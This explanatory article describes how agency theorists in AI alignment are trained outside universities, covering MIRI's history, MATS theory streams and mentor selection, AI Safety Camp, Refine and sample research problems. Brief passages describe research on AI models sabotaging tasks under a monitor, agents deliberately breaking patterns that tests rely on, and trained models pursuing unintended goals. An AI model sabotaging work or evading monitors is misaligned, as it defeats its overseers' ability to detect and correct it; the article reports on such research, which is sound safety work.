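# Training agency theorists outside universities: MATS theory streams, AI Safety Camp and Refine

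## What does an agency theorist do, and why was there no usual way to become one?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, even when those systems are far more capable than the people in charge of them. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A small minority do theory, and some of them work on agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are, how they reason and when others can trust them. An agent is, roughly, anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person or a chess program. An agency theorist is a researcher who does agent foundations or closely related theory.

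There have never been many agency theorists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that started the field, had one full-time technical researcher at the beginning of 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015). Universities offered no standard training, and from about 2022 most newcomers learned the subject in programs that lasted a few months and were independent of universities.

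### The problem of trusting a successor

Abram Demski, an agency theorist who spent years at MIRI, wants to know when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He starts the description of his research group at MATS, one of those short programs, with the case of an agent trusting itself, which is hard even though it looks trivial. One classic version of the difficulty takes only a little logic to explain.

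Suppose a cautious agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is good. It wants to build a successor that is faster but has the same axioms and follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the agent wants a proof that whatever the successor does will be good. Since the successor acts only on proofs, the agent needs to establish this: if these axioms prove an action good, then the action really is good. Any sane reasoner would seem entitled to assume that much about itself. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic gets almost none of it. Write □P for "the system proves P". Löb's theorem is then:

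If the system proves (□P → P), it already proves P.

So the agent can trust the successor's proof that an action is good only if it has already proved this itself, which makes delegating pointless. Nor can it assume for every P that if P is provable, P is true, because P could be "0 = 1", which the system would then prove. The agent can still build a successor with weaker axioms, whose proofs it can trust. But that successor can only build a still weaker one, so a line of self-improving machines would lose some reasoning power at every step. Agency theorists call this the Löbian obstacle.

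The first workshop listed in MIRI's *Research Workshops* was about this obstacle. Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and two people from Google spent eight days on it in Berkeley in November 2012. They found a partial way round a related barrier, Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define its own truth. If a system assigns probabilities to sentences instead of calling them true or false, it can describe its own probabilities with an error as small as one likes. The proof, which uses a fixed-point theorem, shows that such an assignment exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. It is fairly typical of the field for a result to make real progress on a question of principle without producing anything an engineer could install.

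In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI described its aim as clearing up confusions about ideas like "alignment" so that future developers can see the problem properly. It compared the situation to a civilization trying to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

Questions about trust also show how agent foundations differs from prosaic alignment, which is alignment research on AI systems that use present machine-learning methods. To study trust, a prosaic researcher might give an existing model an incentive to sabotage a task and count how often a monitor catches it. Demski worries that such counts generalize badly, because an intelligent agent can notice an otherwise robust pattern and break it on purpose. If so, a safety technique is only as good as the argument from the test to the conclusion, and Demski thinks nobody yet knows how to write that argument for one agent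 trusting another.

Conceptual alignment research is broader than agent foundations. It covers any attempt to state the alignment problem clearly or find new approaches to it, mostly by argument and mathematics. One example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, which argues that training a model on one objective can produce a model that pursues another. The paper starts from machine learning and needs no general theory of what an agent is. The line between this kind of work and agent foundations is not sharp, though. Scott Garrabrant co-wrote both that paper and *Embedded Agency*, a well-known introduction to the problems of agent foundations, and MIRI (2019) reported that he considered them about equally important as accounts of why alignment is hard.

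### Neither mathematics nor science

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes an agency theorist's daily work as reading math books, pacing around, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair writes that an experiment has never seemed to be what was missing. Agents are a real phenomenon, so a theory of them, unlike pure mathematics, can be wrong about the world. The work also differs from ordinary science because the powerful agents in question do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build just for a test. Altair's model is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed.

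The longest reply under Altair's post rejects nearly all of this. The commenter, a self-described outsider to AI safety, points out that humans and current language models are both agents of a sort and can both be tested, and asks why anyone should believe a theory about superintelligence that doesn't explain either. The commenter also suspects that computation was a lucky case, because most intuitive ideas do not formalize so cleanly. Another reader responds by listing concepts that came from armchair thinking, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The first commenter replies that scientists then spent a long time checking such ideas against observation. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a later response to Altair, treats the discussion as a sign that people have not settled what the field is.

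The point about humans and current models is strong, because it would be strange to rely on a general theory of agents that covers no agent anyone can examine. But who is right hardly matters for training. Students of prosaic alignment often learn that an idea is bad when an experiment fails, while students of agent foundations who formalize the wrong concept can spend a year proving correct theorems about it. Their main protection is an experienced person who looks at the definition and tells them it misses the point. A good supervisor therefore matters more here than in most subjects, and the field was short of supervisors.

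### What a doctorate would have supplied

In a PhD, a department usually selects a few people from many applicants and pays them modestly for three to six years. A supervisor suggests a first problem, reads drafts, and explains which ideas to drop. Students have time to take courses and to fail at something, and they work alongside others who are stuck on related problems. At the end, examiners who did not supervise the work judge whether it adds anything new, and the university awards a degree that people who don't know the student will accept.

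Few departments offered training in agent foundations. The reasons are not well documented, but one is probably that the field was so new. A department needs professors who know the subject, and MIRI only set out to create the field in early 2013. It published its first research agenda, under the name "Agent Foundations", in 2014.

The subject also doesn't fit well into any one university department. Demski tells applicants that their fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Philosophical skill helps a researcher see which theorems are worth proving, but without mathematical skill they will struggle to prove them or check anyone else's proofs. Few doctoral programs train people well in both.

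Much of the work came out as technical reports and forum posts, which count for little with academic hiring committees. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new research private by default, whereas a doctoral thesis is normally made public.

Some academics did engage with this work. John Baez of UC Riverside and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, then at the University of Southern California (USC), came to MIRI workshops in 2013. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a decision-theory paper by MIRI's Nate Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. A graduate student with a tolerant supervisor could do some agent foundations on the side, but there was no department where doing it was normal.

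### MIRI as the way in

For most of the 2010s, MIRI was the nearest thing to a training system. Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, he had realized by about 2003 that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the organization turned to that problem instead.

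After the 2012 workshop MIRI held five more in 2013, mostly for people who could already contribute. In 2014 it turned to recruitment. On May 29 MIRI (2014) announced MIRIx, which paid mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers to organize their own workshops. Even a few friends reading MIRI papers together over snacks would qualify. By March 2015 there were 14 groups, around 85 people had attended at least one workshop, and MIRI had grown from one full-time technical researcher to four. It had also written a study guide for students.

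Six introductory workshops followed in the summer of 2015, each three days long. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty (reasoning about mathematical facts that one has not yet worked out), and one on Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about an agent smarter than itself). Going by the names in MIRI's *Research Workshops*, each had four people from MIRI and five to seven visitors, so a newcomer got a lot of attention. At least four of the 40 visitors (Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Vanessa Kosoy) later worked as theorists at MIRI or as its associates. That is a good result for three-day events, but MIRI had invited people who already looked promising, and Demski had been coming since 2013.

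MIRI's closest thing to a course was its Summer Fellows Program, which it ran every year from 2015 with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. The fifth program ran from August 9 to 24, 2019, at Bodega Bay, California, with free food and lodging. MIRI promised participants training in reasoning, a broad grounding in its view of AI safety, and several days of research on open questions alongside its staff. MIRI also took interns, who joined interns from a Berkeley university center at a workshop in July 2018. MIRI's group there included Hubinger and a researcher named Linda Linsefors.

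This was far less training than a doctorate provides. Two weeks is long enough to meet a possible supervisor and find out whether the problems appeal, but not nearly long enough to learn to do the research. Most people could keep learning from MIRI's theorists only by getting a job with them.

### How that door closed

Meanwhile, MIRI had shifted its hiring toward engineers. In 2017 its leaders grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come soon, and they began a second, engineering-heavy line of research alongside its theory work. By late 2019 MIRI typically hired from a different series of 4.5-day workshops, AI Risk for Computer Scientists. It ran eight that year and planned ten for 2020.

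The pandemic interrupted MIRI's recruiting. Then, in December, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) included a statement from Soares that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Soares meant the newer, engineering-heavy work, not agent foundations, and MIRI kept its theorists on. But MIRI had been recruiting largely to staff the newer work, and that recruiting did not resume. In a forum thread, *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), a MIRI board member explained that the organization was hiring less, partly because of the pandemic and partly because some research programs were regrouping. Most of the few open positions did not need the in-person internships through which newcomers had often started. MIRI later wrote that its Agent Foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and that it had not tried to expand the team.

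So MIRI had stopped being the main entry point by about 2021, well before it gave up the research. In 2023 it put policy and public communication first, and MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time. MIRI described the departure as parting ways, while Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. MIRI also closed MIRIx that year. Its next fellowship, which yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025) announced for early 2026, was in technical governance.

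### Three programs outside the universities

AI Safety Camp, which has run since 2018, is the oldest of the three programs that took on some of this work. It puts newcomers into small part-time teams, each led by the person who proposed its topic.

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, began in late 2021 and places trainees with a mentor whose research agenda they share. It scheduled a ten-week round for autumn 2026, from September 28 to December 4, and invited applications to a theory track that listed Demski among its mentors.

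Refine ran once, from August to October 2022, at the AI company Conjecture. It paid five people, including Linsefors, to develop new approaches to alignment instead of working on a mentor's existing one. Adam Shimi designed and ran the program. Hubinger, then at MIRI, had begun mentoring him in 2020.

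## How does a theory stream in MATS work?

A MATS stream consists of one or more mentors, the trainees they choose, and a shared research agenda. MATS staff rely on what MATS calls a "chain of trust" to decide what to back, because they are not experts in every kind of research they support. Advisers choose the mentors, mentors choose the trainees, and trainees often choose their own projects, with staff involved at every step.

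In summer 2022 the program had 31 trainees and 7 mentors, too few to need much of this. It ran for five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 trainees and 100 mentors for that summer's program.

### Advisers choose the mentors

MATS has published the most detail about its winter 2024-25 round. That season, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 trainees in total, but MATS had room for 80. Staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited 30, and ended up with the 12 who had time. They came from safety nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

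The advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10 and suggested how many trainees each applicant should get. Most rated only people in their own areas, and the median applicant got four ratings. An average of 7 or more was normally enough to get in. MATS also took some applicants with averages between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly because it suspected its sample of advisers was biased.

That suspicion was reasonable for theory. Advisers could name several fields, and six of the 12 worked on AI control (keeping an untrusted model from doing damage) or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). Six worked on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a neural network), and only one worked on agent foundations. MATS paid special attention to specialists' ratings when it picked mentors for neglected areas, but with a single specialist, one person's taste could strongly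 influence which agency theorists got trainees.

The process was also hard for outsiders to check. A commenter under MATS's post complained that summary statistics about unnamed advisers were almost useless for auditing a chain of trust. MATS replied that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, as in academic peer review. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review is a recent invention without a great track record. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers and added five more for summer 2025, including the theorists Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Caspar Oesterheld.

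MATS sorted mentors into broad tracks, and theorists belonged to the one called "agency". The winter 2024-25 process had these results:

| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Trainees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |

MATS accepted 40% of mentor applicants in agency and 44% of mentor applicants overall, so theorists did about as well as other applicants. Interpretability researchers did considerably worse. Agency accounted for 17% of mentor applicants but 13% of the 77 trainees, though three more agency trainees would have closed that gap. The agency track covered several subjects besides agent foundations, so it is impossible to tell how applicants in that field fared.

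### Mentors choose the trainees

In 2022, each mentor set questions for applicants to answer in writing. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran MATS at the time, warned that the questions could be hard. This format suited theory well because mentors could test applicants' ability by asking them to do some theory.

Reading every applicant's answers became harder as the number of applications grew. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, 15% in summer 2023 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). These rates, which cover the whole program, show how competitive admission became but are weak evidence of whether the theory trainees got better.

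For summer 2026, MATS centralized much of its selection. An unsigned analysis of that round, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, describes three stages. Applicants first described their background and ticked as many tracks as they liked, and a language model screened out people who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications against rubrics. Only people who scored well could apply to particular streams, where mentors ranked them. The analysis gives the scoring formula for the Empirical track, which gives mathematics 7% of the weight, but not the formula for Theory.

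MATS has not published a count of theory applicants for that round, so the unsigned analysis is the only source. Of 2,203 applicants, 687 selected Theory. Of these, 229 reached the stage where they could apply to streams, so theory mentors never saw applications from the other two thirds. Mentors ranked 75, and 36 received offers. The analysis says Theory applicants got through most stages at higher rates than Empirical ones, but its figures show this only for the mentors' ranking.

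The 36 people did not necessarily all join theory streams. MATS made 126 offers, and 107 of them went to people who had ticked Empirical. The other 19 went to people who had not, so at least 17 of the 36 had ticked both, and some of them may well have gone to mentors who run experiments.

### Settling on a project with Demski

Abram Demski, for example, wants trainees in his stream who can read and write proofs and who know some probability theory and expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. MATS's *Abram Demski* also lists two subjects that help. The more important is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. The other is logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

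Demski's rule that fit is philosophical skill times mathematical skill is a rough guide. It would give a brilliant philosopher with no mathematics a score of zero, yet Demski thinks someone close to that could be "an OK fit". Demski presumably multiplies the two skills to show that improving the weaker one helps most.

Once the program starts, Demski explains where his research stands and asks what interests the trainee. They aim to agree on a topic by week 2. The topics come from his question about trust, which MATS now states more precisely as when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. A trainee might also work on what Demski calls "guessing ahead". If the theory of trust succeeds, it should eventually yield advice for engineers. Guessing ahead means guessing that advice early and looking for machine-learning research that could use it now.

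After that, each trainee by default has a one-hour individual meeting with Demski and a two-hour group meeting every week. Outside collaborators may join the group meeting. Over a ten-week program, this comes to about 10 hours alone with Demski and 20 in a group, out of about 400 hours of work. In summer 2026, Demski mentored from Grand Rapids, Michigan. Most trainees work in Berkeley, so they probably met him mainly by video.

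A weekly hour is normal at MATS, including in streams that do experiments. Demski's stream differs more in how projects are chosen. In one summer 2026 stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assigned the direction and let the trainees choose the tactics. Demski's trainees have more say but less to start from, because much of their work is finding a question precise enough to answer.

A London theory stream in autumn 2026 focused on heuristic arguments, which give good reasons to believe a mathematical statement without proving it. The mentor planned to discuss a few problems with each trainee and give them time to try each one. MATS told applicants to expect to be working almost entirely on a single problem by the third week.

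### Two days a week with Ngo, or a desk at ARC

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, runs a looser stream. He is trying to build a theory of "coalitional agency", or how smaller agents combine into a larger one and how the larger one then changes what its parts value. A company and its employees would be an everyday example. Trainees' work is mostly philosophical and draws on game theory, signaling theory and reinforcement learning.

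According to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, Ngo comes in about two days a week on average and is broadly available then for discussion and brainstorming, with no fixed hour. Trainees can message him on other days, though he prefers to do most of his mentoring in person. He selects mainly for clear reasoning, and he talks through project ideas with each trainee without promising a decision by any particular week. A trainee with only a vague idea probably gains more from a long unplanned conversation than from a scheduled meeting at which they feel they ought to report progress, but these conversations depend on the mentor being in town.

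The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley nonprofit, offers something much closer to a junior research job. ARC wants to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. For example, it looks for ways to estimate a network's average output over random inputs from the network's weights, instead of running the network on thousands of inputs and taking the mean. These "mechanistic" estimates can be made by calculating how the average and spread of the numbers inside the network change from one layer to the next. A trainee might design an algorithm of this kind or find a counterexample where one fails.

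ARC's trainees work in its offices and have much more company than Demski can offer from Grand Rapids. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, they will get at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon. A typical trainee will spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Most work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor.

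In exchange, projects have to fit ARC's agenda, and the mentor and trainee choose among them based on both ARC's needs and the trainee's preferences. ARC also asks for people who might want to join full-time by September 2027, so the stream doubles as a hiring trial. Applicants need mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate from a top-20 university. ARC does not require updateless decision theory or any other agent foundations, and a person could do very well in the stream while learning little about agents.

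### How Wentworth taught research skills

Demski, Ngo and ARC mostly teach by working with the trainee on a problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who mentored in MATS's early rounds, tried to teach the skills directly first. He explained his method in *MATS Models*, a post about his summer 2022 stream.

Wentworth put trainees in teams of three. He argues that the possible theories about any subject vastly outnumber the true ones, so researchers need a lot of information from experiments to narrow them down, but they also need a theory to choose which experiments to run. Few people are good at both, so each team had a theorist and an experimentalist. The third member was a "distillitator", a cross between a distiller, who writes up ideas clearly, and a facilitator. When the theorist had a half-formed idea, the distillitator asked for examples and repeated the idea back until it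 was clear. Distillitators were not supposed to contribute their own ideas, because a theorist can easily replace a vague intuition with somebody else's idea by accident.

Several exercises practiced this kind of conversation. In the conjecture workshop, one person tried to turn an intuition into a mathematical statement while a partner kept interrupting. Wentworth's example starts with someone planning a party for ten guests:

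1. The planner tells a concrete story. Ten people could be doing all sorts of things that night, and the planner wants them all in one room.
2. Then comes a concrete claim. All ten invitations must give the same time and place, or the party fails.
3. The planner generalizes. For a system to steer part of the world into a small set of outcomes, its actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
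4. The planner states this in terms of probabilities. Wentworth's rough version takes the distribution over states of the world in which the party happens, and requires many of the planner's actions to score highly by the expected logarithm of that probability.
5. Finally, the pair "wiggle" the mathematics. They change whatever the formal statement leaves free and check whether the same things are free in the story. A formula that would let half the invitations name a different night has missed the idea.

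Wentworth observed that "approximately 100% of people are not annoying enough" as the partner. The exercise is well designed, because the fifth step is an easy way to catch a wrong definition before anyone proves theorems about it. Trainees can also do it for each other when no mentor is around.

Another exercise, the alignment game tree, was meant to help people choose problems. About 15 trainees filled a shared document with strategies for aligning AI, then the ways each strategy fails, then patches, then the ways the patches fail. Many of them complained that the result was unmanageable. Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on minor subproblems or dead ends, and he hoped the trainees would notice the same obstacles recurring across strategies. His own candidate for such an obstacle is ontology identification, the problem of finding what in an AI system's internal picture of the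 world corresponds to the things people care about. As evidence, he points out that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant arrived at essentially the same problem by different routes. If trainees arrive there too, that is weaker evidence, since Wentworth may have influenced them.

All this had to fit into three weeks of training in a three-month program. Wentworth thought it would take about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. Much of the extra time would go on technical reading and attempts at famous hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of five such problems, including fast factorization of integers and the Collatz conjecture (a simple-looking question about sequences of whole numbers). Together, these attempts took longer than the whole MATS program. He didn't know how often people needed to repeat the workshops or whether the skills lasted, only that people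 reported getting a lot out of doing each one once.

Wentworth's next training program, in late 2022, was longer but less intensive. Participants met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. One of them, Rohan, kept a day-by-day record, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The program covered experiments, writing, theory and strategy. In the first week, trainees had to work out where to put a cup so that a metal ball rolling off a toy ramp would land in it, ideally on the first attempt. In the last week, they went on a virtual stage to get Wentworth's feedback on their research plans.

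Theory week went best for Rohan. Small groups tried to define an agent's boundary mathematically, looked for mistakes in one group's definition, and asked what would go wrong if somebody relied on it heavily. None of them thought they had found the right definition, but Rohan was surprised at how easy it was to come up with interesting ideas. Experiment week was much harder. The main task was to analyze how changing the weights of a small digit-recognizing network affects its errors, and Rohan and several others did not get very far. By the end of the six weeks, Rohan had concluded that he preferred theory and writing to experiments.

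In a comment under the account, Wentworth said that many exercises had needed more time and that he had got the conjecture workshop wrong. A conjecture usually needs two sets of properties, the ones it assumes and the ones it claims will follow. Many trainees stopped after turning an intuitive concept into mathematics, which left them with a definition but no claim to try to prove. Wentworth had not seen this problem in earlier workshops with different people, so even a carefully written exercise seems to have depended on a teacher who could see what a given group was missing.

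Other mentors from 2022 talked more about temperament. Several of the seven interviewed recalled trainees who became discouraged when their first one or two directions failed, while the most promising ones stayed curious. Many trainees also wasted time struggling alone when another trainee nearby could have helped.

### The plan, the talk and the extension

MATS gives trainees shared offices and housing as well as a mentor. Most also meet every week with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and get unstuck but does not set their research direction. For autumn 2026, MATS paid trainees $5,000 a month and covered housing, meals and travel.

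About halfway through, trainees write a research plan. In summer 2023 they had to explain which danger from AI the project addressed, how the project would help, and what they would do. One staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, and the average was 74 out of 100. Trainees did worse on the danger and on how their work would help than on the practical steps. Some mentors told their trainees to spend little effort on the plan and get on with the research. An agency theorist may find it particularly awkward to explain how the project would help, because they can often say only that the work would clear up a confusion and that someone else might later build on it.

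The program ends with a symposium where trainees present their work. MATS expects people in theory streams to have something concrete by then, such as a paper, a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result. It also recognizes that theory takes longer than experiments and expects many trainees to keep refining their results afterwards. A trainee of Demski's who settles on a topic at the end of week 2 has only eight weeks left to find the right definition and then prove something about it.

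The extension phase, 6 to 12 months of funded work after the main program, probably matters more to theorists than to most trainees. They have to apply for it, and about 80% of applicants in recent rounds succeeded, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. The share of all trainees who get an extension can be much lower. In summer 2023, MATS accepted 25 of 33 applicants (76%), but those 25 were only 42% of that summer's 60 trainees. It based those decisions mainly on the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan, and whether the trainee had already won money from an outside funder. From winter 2027, the extension pays $7,680 a month, and MATS lengthens the main program to 12 weeks.

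### How much of MATS is theory?

In winter 2024-25, 13% of trainees had a mentor in the Agency track. In summer 2026, 29% of offers went to people who had ticked Theory. These figures don't show that theory's share more than doubled, because the first counts trainees by their mentor's track and the second counts people under every track they ticked.

The two categories also cover different subjects. MATS defined "agency" as modeling ideal agents, how they interact, and how to align some of them with others. In practice, the category included agent foundations, cooperative AI, value learning (how a system could learn what people want) and shard theory, which holds that training gives a system many context-dependent drives rather than one overall goal. MATS says its 2026 Theory track covers agent foundations, formal models of trust and agency, the theory behind interpretability, and AI welfare,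 which asks whether AI systems can be wronged or harmed. ARC's trainees are now in Theory, but in 2024 MATS might well have put them under interpretability. Agent foundations is in both categories, and MATS has not published a separate count for it.

The Theory track had become broad by the autumn 2026 round. Besides the streams from Demski and ARC and the London stream on heuristic arguments, MATS advertised streams on AI welfare, provable defenses against attacks, and singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. It also listed Lee Sharkey's stream on breaking neural networks into parts to understand how they work. MATS's listings for neighboring rounds overlap, so one or two of these streams may have belonged to the summer round.

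For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists six streams under Theory and more than 30 under Empirical. Four of the six are also listed under Empirical, so only ARC's and Ngo's are purely Theory, and only Ngo's is plainly agent foundations. Demski is not on the list. In winter 2022, the 17 mentors whom SERI advertised included Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy, Andrew Critch and Wentworth, all of whom worked on agent foundations or something close to it. Lists of mentors are weak evidence, since one mentor may take five trainees and another none, but they suggest that agent foundations has become a smaller part of a much bigger program.

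The program has also dropped the word "theory" from its name. It first added an ampersand to the original name, making it "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", so that theory became one of two things the scholars did. Ha (2025), an operations generalist at MATS, still signed with a version of that name in November 2025. In 2026 the organization calls itself MATS Research and describes its field as "AI alignment, transparency and security". The unsigned analysis of the summer round expands the initials as "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security".

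## How does AI Safety Camp get theory done by part-time teams?

AI Safety Camp takes much less time than MATS and accepts many people whom MATS would turn away. Participants work online while keeping their jobs or studies. They work under a project lead, who may be only slightly more experienced than they are, rather than a well-known mentor.

AI Safety Camp invited anyone with a project idea and some research experience to apply to lead a project in its 2026 edition. Applications closed on September 28, 2025, and leads then had three weeks to refine their proposals. The organizers posted the accepted projects, newcomers applied to particular ones, and each lead chose a team by December 21. Teams were scheduled to work from January 12 to April 19, meeting every week, and to present their results in late April. The camp expected everyone to put in about 10 hours a week, whereas it had asked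 team members for at least five in the 2024 edition. Over fourteen weeks, 10 hours a week comes to 140 hours per person, or three and a half weeks of full-time work, compared with about 400 hours for a ten-week MATS program.

The organizers screen projects lightly. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp and coordinated most of its projects until 2025, accepted a proposal if it had a reasonable plan, a coherent explanation of how it would reduce the danger from AI, and no serious risk of doing harm. For the 2024 edition, the organizers rejected a third of the proposals for stopping AI development and a fifth of the rest. By comparison, MATS rejected more than half of its mentor applicants in winter 2024-25. Linsefors wants people to follow their own ideas because she thinks the solution to alignment may well be something nobody has thought of yet. She argues that participants are adults who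 can judge from the written plan whether a project deserves their time. This is hard for newcomers to theory, who usually can't tell a promising definition from a hopeless one.

Linsefors also distinguishes a lead from a mentor. A lead has to plan one project and work on it with the team, which she considers much easier than giving general research guidance. This allows the camp to grow without competing for the few senior people MATS relies on. Stipends are small. Remmelt Ellen explained in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that a lead gets $1,500 and a team member $1,000 for the whole edition, and only if they say it would help. In 2025 the camp couldn't afford to pay every team member who qualified.

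### From choosing a topic together to joining someone else's project

The first camps, starting in 2018, met in person. Ellen, who has organized the camp for most of its history, remembers running the third in a Spanish hotel. The fourth moved online when the pandemic began. In those years, participants formed a team and then chose a topic together.

In 2021, AI Safety Camp had six teams working for four months. One of them trained an AI system to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the end of each level. When the team moved the coin somewhere else, the system ignored it and ran to the end of the level as before. It had kept its skill but had learned the wrong goal. The team published a paper on this. The project suited the camp very well because a few people could plan the experiment, run it and see a clear answer within months.

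In early 2022, Steiner, an independent alignment researcher with a physics PhD, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors from these self-directed editions (*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, 2022). Most of the participants had already spent a year or more thinking about alignment, and teams did about a hundred hours of work. Steiner was surprised that participants had not found their mentors very valuable. Most mentors did not put in a lot of hours, so their teams made their own decisions, and the mentors mainly gave occasional advice and proofread the final report.

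The 2022 edition reversed the order, with senior mentors proposing projects and participants then joining them. Steiner suspected that the organizers wanted to stop teams from picking bad topics, but wasn't sure that better topics would make up for any loss of enthusiasm. From 2023 the organizers also let less established people propose and lead projects, calling them "research leads" and later "project leads". The camp grew from 14 teams in 2023 to 26 projects and 130 participants in 2024.

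### Why evolution builds in modules

One of the 2022 teams wanted to know why living things are modular. People have a separate heart and liver, and the cells within each organ interact far more with one another than with the rest of the body. Networks that researchers evolve on a computer often lack such modules. The team looked for a mathematical explanation of when selection produces modules, using John Wentworth's idea of selection theorems. A selection theorem describes the internal structure a system will tend to have if a process such as evolution, training or market competition has selected it for doing well in certain environments. In a classic example, if nobody can trap a gambler in a set of bets that is certain to lose money, the gambler's odds must obey the laws of probability.

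Biologists already had a promising lead from 2005, when Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small circuits to compute a logical function of four inputs. The circuits had to output "yes" only if the first two inputs differed from each other and the last two did too. When this goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits worked but had no clearly separate parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between "both pairs differ" and "at least one pair differs". The circuits became modular, with a separate part checking each pair and another combining the answers, so only the combining part had to change after each switch.

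This suggests that an environment whose demands change one part at a time selects for systems with parts that match those demands. A selection theorem would establish exactly when that happens and whether it also applies to neural networks trained by other methods. If it does, researchers might be able to find the part of an AI system that represents its goals and study it separately.

LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* list of posts includes two on this subject from April 4, 2022. One introduces the project, and the other reviews theories of modularity from biology. Neither proves a selection theorem, but according to Ellen, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI, gave the team $125,000 to continue. Lucius Bushnaq, a team member, has said the research was still influencing his group's work at the safety organization Apollo Research two years later.

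### When should an agent not do its best?

Jeremy Gillen's 2023 team studied soft optimization, which means pursuing a goal less than fully in case the goal is slightly wrong. The best-known method is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI in 2015. Suppose an AI assistant considers 1,000 plans that a sensible person might come up with, all equally likely. It scores them by a measure that mostly matches what its owners want. One plan would be disastrous but gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the measure.

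- A maximizer picks the plan with the highest score, so it always causes the disaster.
- A 10% quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans. It causes the disaster 1 time in 100.
- A person choosing at random from all 1,000 plans would cause it 1 time in 1,000.

A quantilizer that uses the top fraction *q* of plans can make any bad outcome at most 1/*q* times as likely as if the person chose. Here 1/*q* is 10. A smaller fraction gives better scores but weaker protection. With the top 1%, the disaster happens 1 time in 10. The method also depends on the original plans being mostly safe. If 100 of the 1,000 were disasters with top scores, the 10% quantilizer would always choose one.

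Gillen and five participants planned to improve on this, starting from the intuition that an agent should hold back because it is unsure what people want. But AI Safety Camp (2023) reported that they spent most of their time on the philosophy of agents and on simple examples of Goodhart's curse, which is an agent's tendency to overestimate the value of the option it rates highest.

Their main conclusion, which went against the intuition, was that uncertainty about what people want gives an agent no further reason to hold back once its calculation includes that uncertainty. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that people want one thing and 30% sure that they want another. It can score each plan under each possibility and take the weighted average, 0.7 × the first score + 0.3 × the second. If those probabilities are right, the plan with the highest average is the best choice available, and picking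 at random from the top tenth can only do worse on average.

There is a reason to use soft optimization if the agent's probabilities are wrong. The team found situations in which small mistakes in an agent's starting assumptions do a lot of damage. For example, an agent that assumes its measurements never contain large errors will take an absurdly high score at face value, while one that expects an occasional huge error will be suspicious. So the case for soft optimization has to come from the designers' doubts about the agent's beliefs, and the agent's own doubts about its goal are not enough. Someone trained in decision theory could probably have predicted this, but the team learned from it that its first question was the wrong one.

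Benjamin Kolb, one of the participants, returned to the subject in 2025 with a new team, this time to run experiments. AI Safety Camp (2025) says they built practical versions of the quantilizer and compared them with a more common method, which penalizes a system for moving too far from a chosen reference behavior. The quantilizers did better in both tests, one of which used language models. However, two tests are limited evidence, and the team had trouble finding tests with a suitable reference behavior.

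### Must something that acts like an agent be built like one?

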